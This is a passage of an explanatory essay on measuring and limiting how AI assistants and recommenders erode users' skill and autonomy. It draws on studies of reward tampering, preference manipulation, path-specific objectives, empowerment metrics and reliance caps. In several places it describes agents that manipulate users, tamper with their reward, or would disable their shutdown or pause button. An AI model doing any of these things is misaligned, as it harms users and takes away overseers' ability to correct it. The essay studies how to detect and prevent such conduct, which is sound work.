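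Results varied widely by behaviour. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on value manipulation, at 25.1%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's. On deferring decisions, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, while xAI's averaged 17.8%. Scores could also change sharply between versions. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on social boundaries, but the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about its successor. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier.

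The marking involves disputable judgments. In the value-manipulation tests, a user might care more about palindromes than money, and the assistant loses points for steering them towards the money, though many people would want a friend to ask whether they meant it. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, while individual raters' agreement with the average of the others was 0.32.

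The learning tests relate to competence, and the tests of value manipulation, misinformation and important decisions relate mostly to authenticity. The benchmark covers little about control, such as whether a user can take her work elsewhere. Each test is a single message from a simulated user, so the benchmark measures the assistant's behavior rather than its effects on people who use it for a year. Sturgeon and colleagues call for randomized trials to study those effects, and ask developers not to train for high scores.

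### A comparison group

Even a perfect measure of Anna's skill needs a baseline. Suppose her school can measure skill exactly in every period.

| What the school watches | First sign of a problem | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Homework score | Never | The score rises in every period |
| Skill compared with the previous period | Period 5 | 0.643, down from 0.645 |
| Skill compared with the start | Period 9 | 0.587, down from 0.600 |
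| Skill compared with similar pupils who have no assistant | Period 2 | 0.634 against 0.639 |

A comparison group reveals the gap three periods before Anna's skill begins to fall, while she is still improving. The pupils in the group have to resemble her, but those who avoid AI may be more diligent or have stricter parents. A *randomized holdout* solves this problem. The company withholds the assistant from some pupils chosen at random, so on average the groups differ only in whether they have it.

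Many companies instead compare a new version with an old one. This shows whether the new version is worse, but both could leave pupils below their baseline. If the old version already does most of the homework, the difference between the two may be close to zero.

A *staggered release* gives the assistant to some schools earlier than others and uses the schools still waiting as the comparison group. It is easier to defend to parents because every school eventually gets the assistant, but the comparison ends when the last school does. In the homework example, a release that takes four periods would end with a gap of 0.029. Nobody would be able to measure the gap of 0.198 in period 10.

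A *withdrawal period*, in which people who have used the assistant work without it for a while, shows how quickly an ability returns. If Anna stops using the assistant in period 10, she is back at her starting level after 2 periods. She needs 12 to reach the level that the comparison group had in period 10, and by then that group has improved further. The gap between them halves only every 13 or 14 periods. People who have just lost the assistant may do badly on an early test out of annoyance, and testing them again a few weeks later would separate this from lost skill. The company should also choose at random who loses the assistant, since pupils who give it up voluntarily may be the most confident.

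*Spillovers*, which are effects on people who do not have the assistant, are a problem for all three designs. Holdout pupils may copy solutions from friends who have it, or teachers may set harder homework for everyone. Suppose copying leads the comparison group to hand over half as much work as Anna does. The measured gap in period 10 is then 0.099 instead of 0.198, because the comparison group has lost skill too. Choosing whole schools by lot reduces copying between the groups, but it cannot remove the influence of a product that has changed how the whole country teaches.

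### When nobody is unaffected

At the scale of a whole society, there may be no comparison group. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. All three serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on human work. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. If AI does most of the work and supplies most of the revenue, that reason weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that are funded by oil revenue and are less responsive to their citizens.

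In their milder scenario, people become richer while they lose influence, so growth and prosperity hide the change, just as Anna's rising score hides her falling skill. In their more extreme scenario, people end up unable to afford basic needs. That outcome depends on several steps nobody has been able to test, including that losses in the economy, culture and politics reinforce each other and that governments fail to respond in time. But the change is hard to measure in the milder scenario too.

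Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack external reference points for such systems. A country that kept AI out would be a poor comparison group, because it would still trade and compete with countries that used it. They suggest tracking several quantities over time instead:

- the share of economic output that comes from AI, counted separately from labour and capital,
- the share of major company decisions that AI systems mainly make,
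- the share of widely read or watched material that people mainly create,
- the complexity of laws, as a sign of whether citizens can still understand them.

These measures would be useful, but they are proxies themselves. Laws can become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI, and a company may hand over decisions that its managers are glad to give up. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish useful help from harmful displacement as an open research question. Without a comparison group, a trend also cannot show what would have happened otherwise.

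Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, question whether an AI-free human baseline still exists. Words typical of language models have entered academic writing and even podcasts, so people who never use AI hear its phrasing from others. Archived texts from before AI can provide clean training data, but they do not show how people would behave today without AI. Changes in vocabulary are far less serious than changes in judgment, and some baselines are probably more intact than others. Researchers can still find children who have not yet used an assistant for algebra, but it is much harder to find adults who formed their political opinions without any AI-generated or AI-selected material.

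### How many people and how long

A real test is less exact than the school's perfect one, because pupils differ and have good and bad days. The number of people a study needs depends on *d*, the size of the effect divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results are spread. For two equal groups, the standard formula is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2} \text{ people per group}.$$

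The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which is called the study's *power*. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 390 people per group, and detecting one a quarter as large, 0.05, requires about 6,300, or sixteen times as many.

Choosing whole classes at random protects against copying, but a study then needs more pupils to detect small effects, because pupils in a class share a teacher. If classes have 25 pupils and a tenth of the variation in results is between classes, the study needs 3.4 times as many pupils, about 1,330 instead of 390.

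A small study can detect the gap once it has grown, but pupils lose more skill in the meantime. Suppose the standard deviation of skill is 0.15, an invented figure. Suppose also that the school withdraws the assistant two periods after it gets the result, and that the pupils finish school in period 12.

| Period of the test | Gap in skill | Pupils needed per group | Gap when they finish school |
|---|---|---|---|
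| 2 | 0.005 | 14,000 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 1,600 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 420 | 0.052 |
| 6 | 0.070 | 72 | 0.103 |

A study with 72 pupils per group detects the problem reliably only in period 6, and the pupils leave with about five times the loss that the largest study would have allowed. Monitoring is useful only if people can detect a loss and respond to it before it becomes hard to reverse. For Anna, that point is the end of school, since she may never practise algebra again. Kulveit and colleagues think political systems may have tipping points beyond which people no longer have enough influence to correct the course, but nobody knows where these are. Real effects can also be slow to appear. The shortfall in entrance exams that Strömberg and colleagues estimated took about two years to develop, so a six-month trial would have missed most of it.

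Harm concentrated in a few people is hard to detect in an average. If an assistant lowers a skill by one standard deviation in 2% of its users and leaves the others unchanged, the average effect is 0.02 standard deviations, which takes about 39,000 people per group to detect. A company that can identify the vulnerable users in advance, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues learned to do, could study them separately with far fewer people.

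Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. A company that runs ten independent tests at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, even if its assistant does no harm. It can set a stricter level for each test, but then it needs more participants to detect the same effect. A study that finds no effect is weak evidence of safety unless it was large enough to detect an effect that matters.

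### Which changes count as harm

A large trial might find that users make fewer decisions alone and want different things than the comparison group does. They may have been manipulated, or they may have learned something and sensibly handed over routine tasks. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno distinguish asking an AI system for information from *delegation*, in which a person bases an important decision on its answer with little checking, comparison or independent thought. They note that most studies record only what people intend or report, rather than the decisions themselves. Even observing delegation would not establish harm, because AI advice can help people who could not afford an expert.

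Asking users whether they feel in control would not be enough to detect the divergence. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes *objective* empowerment, the control a person could have in principle, from *subjective* empowerment, the control she believes she has. The two differ when she is wrong about the effects of her actions. For example, a user might believe she can easily do without her assistant because she has never tried. The assistant may also have changed how she judges its influence on her.

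Three criteria seem promising: whether the person agreed to the influence beforehand, whether she endorses it afterwards, and whether she can reverse it. The examples of Bob and Derek test these criteria, as do three other examples. One, from Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, is a therapy robot that hides a stroke patient's true progress because this may help her recover.

| Case | Agreed beforehand | Endorses it afterwards | Reversible |
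|---|---|---|---|
| Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist | No | Yes | Yes, if the system stops |
| Derek becomes a poet | Yes | No | Only in part |
| A pupil unexpectedly comes to love mathematics | No | Yes | Perhaps not |
| A driver loses the ability to plan routes | Roughly | Usually | Yes, with practice |
| A robot misleads a stroke patient about her progress | No | Perhaps | Yes, by telling her |

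None of the criteria works alone. Prior consent would rule out the pupil's love of mathematics, which she could hardly have agreed to before she knew what it was like, but it would allow Derek's misery. Later endorsement and reversibility would both allow what happened to Bob. Requiring agreement both before and after, a milder form of unambiguous desirability, would rule out all three cases. Counting how many criteria each case meets is no better, because Bob's case meets two and the pupil's perhaps only one.

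Bob and the pupil differ in how the change came about. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues ask whether an influence is secret, bypasses a person's reason or is hard to resist. The means can be secret even when the aim is known. A user may know that a video service tries to keep her watching without knowing that it does so by recommending videos more and more sympathetic to a conspiracy theory. A good mathematics teacher gives reasons that the pupil can examine and reject. A trial should therefore record how the assistant brought about a change as well as how large the change was.

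The criteria still have narrower uses. Consent helps identify delegation that people have chosen. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues give the examples of following a recipe and studying a set curriculum, where people accept less choice because it helps them reach a goal. But consent covers only what the person understood, so someone who asks for help with her messages has not thereby agreed to lose the ability to write them.

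Users' endorsement of a change in what they want is more informative if researchers ask for it after users have spent some weeks without the assistant. Researchers can also describe the change to people in the holdout group and ask whether they would accept it. Because these people began with similar wants and the assistant has not influenced them, their answers are the best available estimate of what users would have said at the start. If most of the holdout group would refuse a change that most users approve of, the approval may be a result of the assistant's influence. The groups would also disagree if users had simply learned something, so the disagreement is a reason to examine how the assistant influenced users, but it doesn't settle whether that influence was improper.

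Reversibility is most useful for deciding how much evidence a company needs before it releases a product. If users could recover a lost ability within weeks, the company could reasonably learn from a careful trial. If recovery would take years, or users would have missed their chance to learn the skill, the company should have good evidence before it starts.

### What a diagram can rule out before release

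Trials can begin only once people use the system. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses *causal influence diagrams* to examine an agent's incentives before then. In these diagrams, squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent rewards, and circles represent anything else that matters. Solid arrows show what can affect what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides.

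Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its reward. So influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards.

For the homework assistant, let *A* be the choice between a hint and a full solution, *S* the pupil's skill next week and *M* her mark next week. If the assistant's reward includes next week's mark, the diagram contains the path

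$$A \to S \to M.$$

The assistant may then have an instrumental goal to change her skill. The path does not show whether the assistant would gain by raising or lowering it, or would gain at all, because an arrow means only that one thing *can* depend on another. Everitt and colleagues therefore use the diagrams only to show that an instrumental goal is absent.

An agent may still change people even when the diagram shows it has no reason to. If the company rewards the assistant only for tonight's mark, the path through *S*, the pupil's skill next week, no longer leads to a reward, so changing her skill cannot be an instrumental goal. But the arrow from *A* to *S* remains. Full solutions still take away her practice, so her skill continues to erode as a by-product.

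A second rule concerns information. Suppose the assistant asks a pupil what she wants to learn, and her answer can affect the assistant's reward only by changing what the assistant does later. The assistant then has a reason to make her answer more informative, but no other reason to influence it. Everitt and colleagues caution that even this incentive can cause problems, for instance if an agent forcefully interrogates people about their preferences.

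These conclusions depend on the diagram having the right arrows. A diagram of one evening's training would miss the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied, which selects learners by their later results. The company would have to include its own choice between versions in the diagram, along with everything that affects that choice. It might easily leave out the arrow from a pupil's tiredness to her rating.

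The diagrams also do not settle which influences are legitimate. In Everitt and colleagues' main example, an agent on a grid should collect diamonds, but its reward function starts out favouring rocks. Visiting the user corrects the error, but the agent can earn more reward by changing the settings itself so that both rocks and diamonds count. This counts as tampering only because the researchers specified which squares belong to the reward function and how the agent may affect them. A company would likewise have to decide which ways of changing a pupil's ratings are acceptable, such as teaching her to recognize a good explanation.

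Some pre-release checks are impossible to fail. Oberman considers a rule that no single message may shift a person's behaviour by more than her current reliance allows. Every message satisfies this rule, because she ignores the advice whenever she isn't relying on it. The system in the earlier example would pass on all 21 cultivating messages, and it would also pass a check at launch that the user's reliance was zero. Reliance changes after launch, so someone has to keep measuring it.

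### Monitoring in 2025 and 2026

Developers and researchers already have many of the necessary methods, but have mostly used them separately. Sharma and colleagues looked directly for risks to autonomy in Claude conversations, but their study had no comparison group. OpenAI's A/B tests of the GPT-4o update had comparison groups, but OpenAI relied on users' approval to judge the update.

*HumanAgencyBench* can compare models before anyone uses them, but it doesn't measure outcomes for people. Studies such as the Turkish trial assign participants to groups at random and test them without assistance, but cover only a few sessions with one product. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues called for stronger monitoring of deployed systems and their influence on users.

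A company that already runs A/B tests could combine these methods at fairly modest cost. It could keep a random group on a version that gives hints, or without the assistant where practical, for a year instead of a few weeks. Volunteers from each group could take a short unaided test every few months and say, after a break from the product, whether they want to return to it. The company would need to invite both groups the same way and track who drops out, because the users who depend most on the assistant may be the least willing to take a break.

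## What changes to the objective or the deployment achieve

If a company finds that its assistant leaves pupils less able to work alone, it can change what it scores the assistant on, or limit how long and how much pupils use it. Removing an agent's incentive to change people may do nothing to stop skills from fading through lack of practice. Most remedies also lower the agent's score or make it less helpful.

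### Revising the proxy at intervals

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the harm comes from an agent that keeps increasing the same incomplete proxy forever. They also study a version in which a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the agent off.

Regular reviews alone cannot guarantee against a loss, because between two reviews an agent could destroy a great deal of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in a measured one. Only switching the agent off immediately would guarantee against one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* agent, which puts everything it takes from the omitted features into the measured ones.

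The person also has to choose the right features for each new proxy. The *sensitivity* of feature *i* is

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

the utility gained per unit of the limited resource spent on it. If the proxy covers the features that are currently most sensitive, and values them as the person does, then every efficient rise in the proxy also raises true utility, as long as the world stays close enough to its present state. An agent that moves slowly enough to remain in that region until the next review therefore benefits the person in every interval.

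In the recommender example, the sensitivity of a feature with value *s* is 1/(2*s*). It starts at 0.5 for revenue and quality but only 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers are right to begin with a proxy of revenue and quality. Once all four features reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop. Stopping there gives the best possible total and avoids the later fall under the fixed proxy.

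The scheme removes the assumption that an omission is permanent, but it requires designers to know the level of every feature at each review. Well-being is no easier to measure at a review than it was when they left it out of the proxy. The designers also need an agent that changes the world slowly and doesn't stop them from revising its proxy.

The proof also assumes that the reviewers' utility function never changes. Suppose the designers use their service every day and come to care only a tenth as much about diversity and well-being. They keep going past 5 and stop with revenue and quality at about 7.04 and the other two at about 0.70. They see an improvement at each review, but by their original standard the total is 15.5, less than the 16 they started with. The guarantee fails if the system changes what its reviewers value. People outside the service could do the reviewing, as a holdout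 group could for the homework assistant, provided the service hasn't influenced them too.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an agent that keeps every feature omitted from its proxy constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. If the person also revises the proxy regularly, each time pairing the most sensitive feature with the least sensitive one, the process reaches the best possible state. They acknowledge that it is difficult to make an agent leave a large and unknown set of features alone. A company that knew to protect unaided practice could forbid its assistant from reducing it, but protecting a skill that nobody thought to list is harder.

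### Penalizing changes in what people want

A company could also make it expensive for a system to change what people want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose to do this before release. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, and use it to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then train the new recommender on simulated users with an objective that scores each chosen item three times:

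$$\hat r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\,\hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}}).$$

Here *u*ₜ is the user's preferences at step *t*, *u*₀ is her initial preferences, and *u*ₜ with the label "rnd" is the preferences she would have developed with random recommendations. The function *r̂* is her engagement with the item, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. An item that appeals to her only because the recommender has changed her preferences scores well on the first term and badly on the other two.

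Whether the added terms are enough to prevent influence depends on their weights. Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, would keep his original preferences if the system left him alone, so both terms use his original judgment. If both weights are ν, a long run of conspiracies yields a reward of 100 − 200ν per step, and doing nothing yields 10 + 20ν. With ν = 1, influencing Bob never yields more total reward than doing nothing. With ν below about 0.41, it does if the horizon is long enough. At ν = 0.4, that takes 100 steps, compared with just over two without the added terms.

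Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. The users started near 130° but chose more predictably in two other regions, which made them easier to engage there. An ordinary recommender trained for long-term engagement moved them far from their starting point and concentrated them in one region. A *myopic* recommender, which looked only one step ahead, did the same, but less. The table gives average totals over ten steps, with all three terms weighted equally in the penalized versions.

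| Engagement judged by | Myopic | Long-term | Myopic, penalized | Long-term, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum as reported | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The penalized long-term recommender kept users closer to both comparison paths. Its higher sum is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalty trained it to raise that sum. Engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few companies would agree.

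Those recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, which no company could do with real people before release. When Carroll and colleagues trained on the learned model instead, the penalized recommender still scored 15.52 with the simulated users, while the unpenalized one scored 3.36. The learned model ranked the two correctly but predicted 7.17 for the unpenalized one instead of 3.36. Companies most need an accurate warning about the recommender that changes people most, and the model's predictions were therefore least accurate where they mattered most to a company.

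The method also requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built their simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded. They concede that real preferences are more complicated and that the penalty will also discourage harmless changes. For example, an assistant would be penalized for inspiring a new love of mathematics in a pupil. The term for initial preferences also brings back some of the risk of reward lock-in.

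This kind of penalty compares where people end up with where they would otherwise have been, so it applies to side effects as well as to changes that benefit the agent. It could reduce erosion that happens as a by-product, but only if the company added a measure of skill, because the version that Carroll and colleagues tested covers only preferences.

### Ignoring the gain from changing people

Deciding which preferences people should have is difficult and perhaps improper. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to avoid that decision by making the agent indifferent to part of the person. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. Someone's political beliefs might be an example.

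In a causal influence diagram for the homework assistant, let *A* be its reply, *S* the help the pupil gets tonight, *Z* her ability and willingness to work alone, and *R* the sum of tonight's rating and next week's. The reply can affect the ratings along two paths:

$$A \to S \to R \qquad\text{and}\qquad A \to Z \to R.$$

If the company treats *Z* as delicate, it can train the assistant on the effect that runs through *S* alone:

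1. Choose a default reply, here a hint.
2. Predict what *Z* would be after a hint.
3. Score every possible reply with its real effect on *S*, but with *Z* as it would be after a hint.
4. Train the assistant to choose the reply with the highest score.

With invented ratings, the calculation looks like this:

| Reply | Rating tonight | Effect on the pupil | Rating next week | Ordinary total | Path-specific total |
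|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 7 | Keeps practising | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| Remark that discourages trying | 6 | Stops trying and is easier to please | 10 | 16 | 13 |
| Full solution | 8 | Misses practice | 7 | 15 | 15 |

The ordinary assistant discourages her because that adds 3 points next week. The path-specific total leaves those points out, so the assistant gains nothing by discouraging her. But it now chooses the full solution, which is better than a hint tonight, and she still misses practice, which is by-product erosion. The path-specific total leaves out her lost skill along with everything else in *Z*.

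Subtracting more than 1 point for missed practice would make the hint the best reply. Someone would then have to measure practice and decide how many points it is worth, which is the kind of judgment the method is meant to avoid. The tutoring chatbot in the Turkish trial was instructed to give hints instead of answers, which protected exam marks more directly.

Farquhar and colleagues recognize that the method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and are exposed to many competing influences. Skill is unlikely to be stable, because it declines whenever someone stops practising, whatever the reason.

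The agent can also still benefit from changes it did not seek. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and gets a reward of 10. An agent trained as if the person always stayed on the path takes the long way and gets a reward of 1. But if the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues often want this flexibility, but it means an assistant whose pupil has stopped trying would have no reason to help her start again.

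They also tested the method in the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, where an outer loop selects among recommenders. They calculated each recommender's score as if it had not affected users' preferences. This slowed the drift in preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But preferences still drifted because the simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Krueger and colleagues had proposed moving recommenders between groups of users as a countermeasure. This slowed the drift at first but eventually led to more of it, because it also made the recommendations more accurate.

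Applying the method to real people is harder. A company cannot run a trial to learn how a discouraged pupil would rate next week's help if she had not been discouraged. Farquhar and colleagues explain that, beyond a single step, experiments generally cannot identify these effects without further assumptions, so developers need a good simulation. Developers also need to observe states such as beliefs and decide which parts of a person are delicate.

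### Making people's power the objective

Instead of protecting people from the score, developers could make the score about what people can do. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an agent that tries to increase people's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. It does not guess which goal a person has. Her power in a given situation is

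$$W = \log_2 X, \qquad X = \sum_g V(g)^2,$$

where *V*(*g*) is the estimated probability that she would reach goal *g* if she pursued it, given her limited information and her mistakes. If she can choose between two certain outcomes, *X* is 2 and her power is 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes of its own, *X* is 4 × ¼ = 1 and her power is 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities makes reliable options count for more.

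This removes the gain from making people easier to please, because the score does not include their approval or present wants. Bob enjoys conspiracy theories more than he used to, but that would not raise his system's score.

The agent must also weigh one person's power against another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Oberman, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner found that an assistant with an empowerment objective can disempower bystanders. They used small grid worlds with an assistant, the person it helps and a bystander. They estimated everyone's empowerment from many simulated runs and compared it with a world in which the assistant moves at random. That baseline may hide some harm, because an assistant that moves at random can get in people's way too.

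Suppose an assistant clears boxes out of its user's path and into a bystander's. The user goes from 4 guaranteed options to 32, and the bystander from 2 to 1. The user gains 3 bits and the bystander loses 1, so even an assistant that added up everyone's bits would move the boxes. Heitzig and Potham instead have the agent keep the sum of 1/*X* over all people low. In the example, moving the boxes would raise that sum from 0.75 to about 1.03, so the agent leaves them alone. Under this rule, if one person drops from two options to one, no gain to a single other person who already has a choice can make up for it, but the combined gains of enough people can.

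In a small simulation with one person behind a locked door, the agent learned in all five training runs to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside, although it did not know where she wanted to go. Heitzig and Potham also work out that, in other simple situations, such an agent would sometimes ask for confirmation before acting and would not offer people more options than they could handle.

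Other results are less reassuring. The agent would generally disable a button that destroys it, because people would lose its help for good. If it considered itself very useful, it might disable the pause button too. It might also mislead people about how others will behave if that helped them reach more goals.

Limiting dependence on the agent requires an extra rule, because the metric counts what people can achieve with its help. If an assistant gets 95% of problems right however little the pupil knows, her skill hardly affects the estimate of what she can achieve. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the agent assume a small risk that it will start acting at random, or even against people's power. In a simple version with an assumed 1% chance that the assistant is unavailable, a fall in the pupil's unaided success rate from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the estimate by only 0.003. A small improvement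 in the assistant's help would easily outweigh that. A larger assumed risk would protect her skill better, but it would also lead the agent to prepare her for failures that rarely happen.

The power metric therefore becomes another proxy. Heitzig and Potham expect the agent to "not disempower humans (by definition)", but this is true only of power as they define it. The metric does not cover authenticity, since someone can have many options and still hold wants that she would have rejected. If protecting authenticity uses time or attention that could increase measured power, the exchange argument applies again.

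Heitzig and Potham anticipate this, citing Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result. Their agent maximizes *softly*, choosing better actions more often without always choosing the best one. This limits how strongly it optimizes a flawed measure, but it also means the agent sometimes chooses worse actions even when the measure is right. An imperfect measure of power is probably still a better target than clicks, because it includes more of what autonomy requires. But the company would need a separate way to check what the measure leaves out.

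### Caps, resets and launch-time checks

A company can also limit the agent's relationship with the user without changing the objective. Oberman compares three such limits in the advice model, where an agent can *cultivate* reliance but immediately loses a little approval by doing so.

A check at launch is the weakest of these changes, because reliance can grow afterwards. With the costs from the earlier 21-round example and a discount factor of 0.96, the agent stops cultivating reliance only after it has passed 0.95. Oberman proves that no bound based only on reliance at launch, and not on the horizon, can rule out an almost total loss of control. A launch check can still catch a model that gives bad advice from the first day.

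A *cap* keeps reliance below a fixed level, whatever happens in the conversations. If the cap is 0.2, the pupil who chooses between a hard and an easy exercise can always guarantee at least 0.8 of the value she would get alone. The agent still has an incentive to cultivate reliance up to the cap. The cap also limits good advice as much as bad, and somebody has to enforce it. Oberman points out that users themselves may enforce it.

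Even a low cap on reliance offers little protection against permanent decisions. Suppose the agent advises the pupil every evening to drop mathematics, and her reliance stays at 0.05. The chance that she is still taking it after 50 evenings is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

A *reset* returns reliance to zero after a fixed number of rounds. It can remove the incentive altogether, because the agent may not have time to recover the cost of cultivating. Take an approval bonus of *a* = 1, a cost of *c* = 0.1, messages that close a hundredth of the gap to full reliance (*n* = 0.01), and a discount factor of 0.95. A cultivating message in the first round costs 0.1 and adds 0.01 to approval in each later round of the session. In a session of τ rounds, the discounted gain is

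$$0.01\,(0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots + 0.95^{\tau-1}).$$

This is 0.097 for 15 rounds and 0.102 for 16, so the best policy for approval never cultivates in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round sessions. Without resets, the same agent would send 64 cultivating messages and bring reliance to about 0.47.

The safe length depends on how quickly people come to rely on the agent. In the 21-round example, where reliance grows faster, cultivating it increases total approval in any session longer than two rounds, and a limit that short would make the assistant almost useless for homework. A reset also doesn't limit how much influence an agent can build within a session. If messages that each close a tenth of the gap don't reduce approval, or the agent sends them for some other reason, reliance can reach 0.77 by the last of 15 rounds.

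Wiping the assistant's memory, which is how Oberman describes the reset, does not delete the pupil's habits, and she may return the next day as trusting as before. She would probably need time away from the assistant to become less reliant on it. The company would also have to keep later sessions out of the score it uses to choose between versions, or selection could still favour one that builds reliance slowly. A memory wipe also has a drawback, because an assistant that forgets her mistakes from last week cannot help her work on them.

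As Oberman notes, neither limit reverses decisions that people have already made or brings back lost skill.

A cap on how much work the pupil hands over would do more for her skill, because it also guarantees practice. If the school in the homework example capped that share at a fifth, her skill would eventually settle at 0.8, while without a cap it would fall towards zero once she handed over everything. Her homework score would be 0.83 with the cap instead of 0.95, so a company that judged the rule by homework scores would want to remove it.
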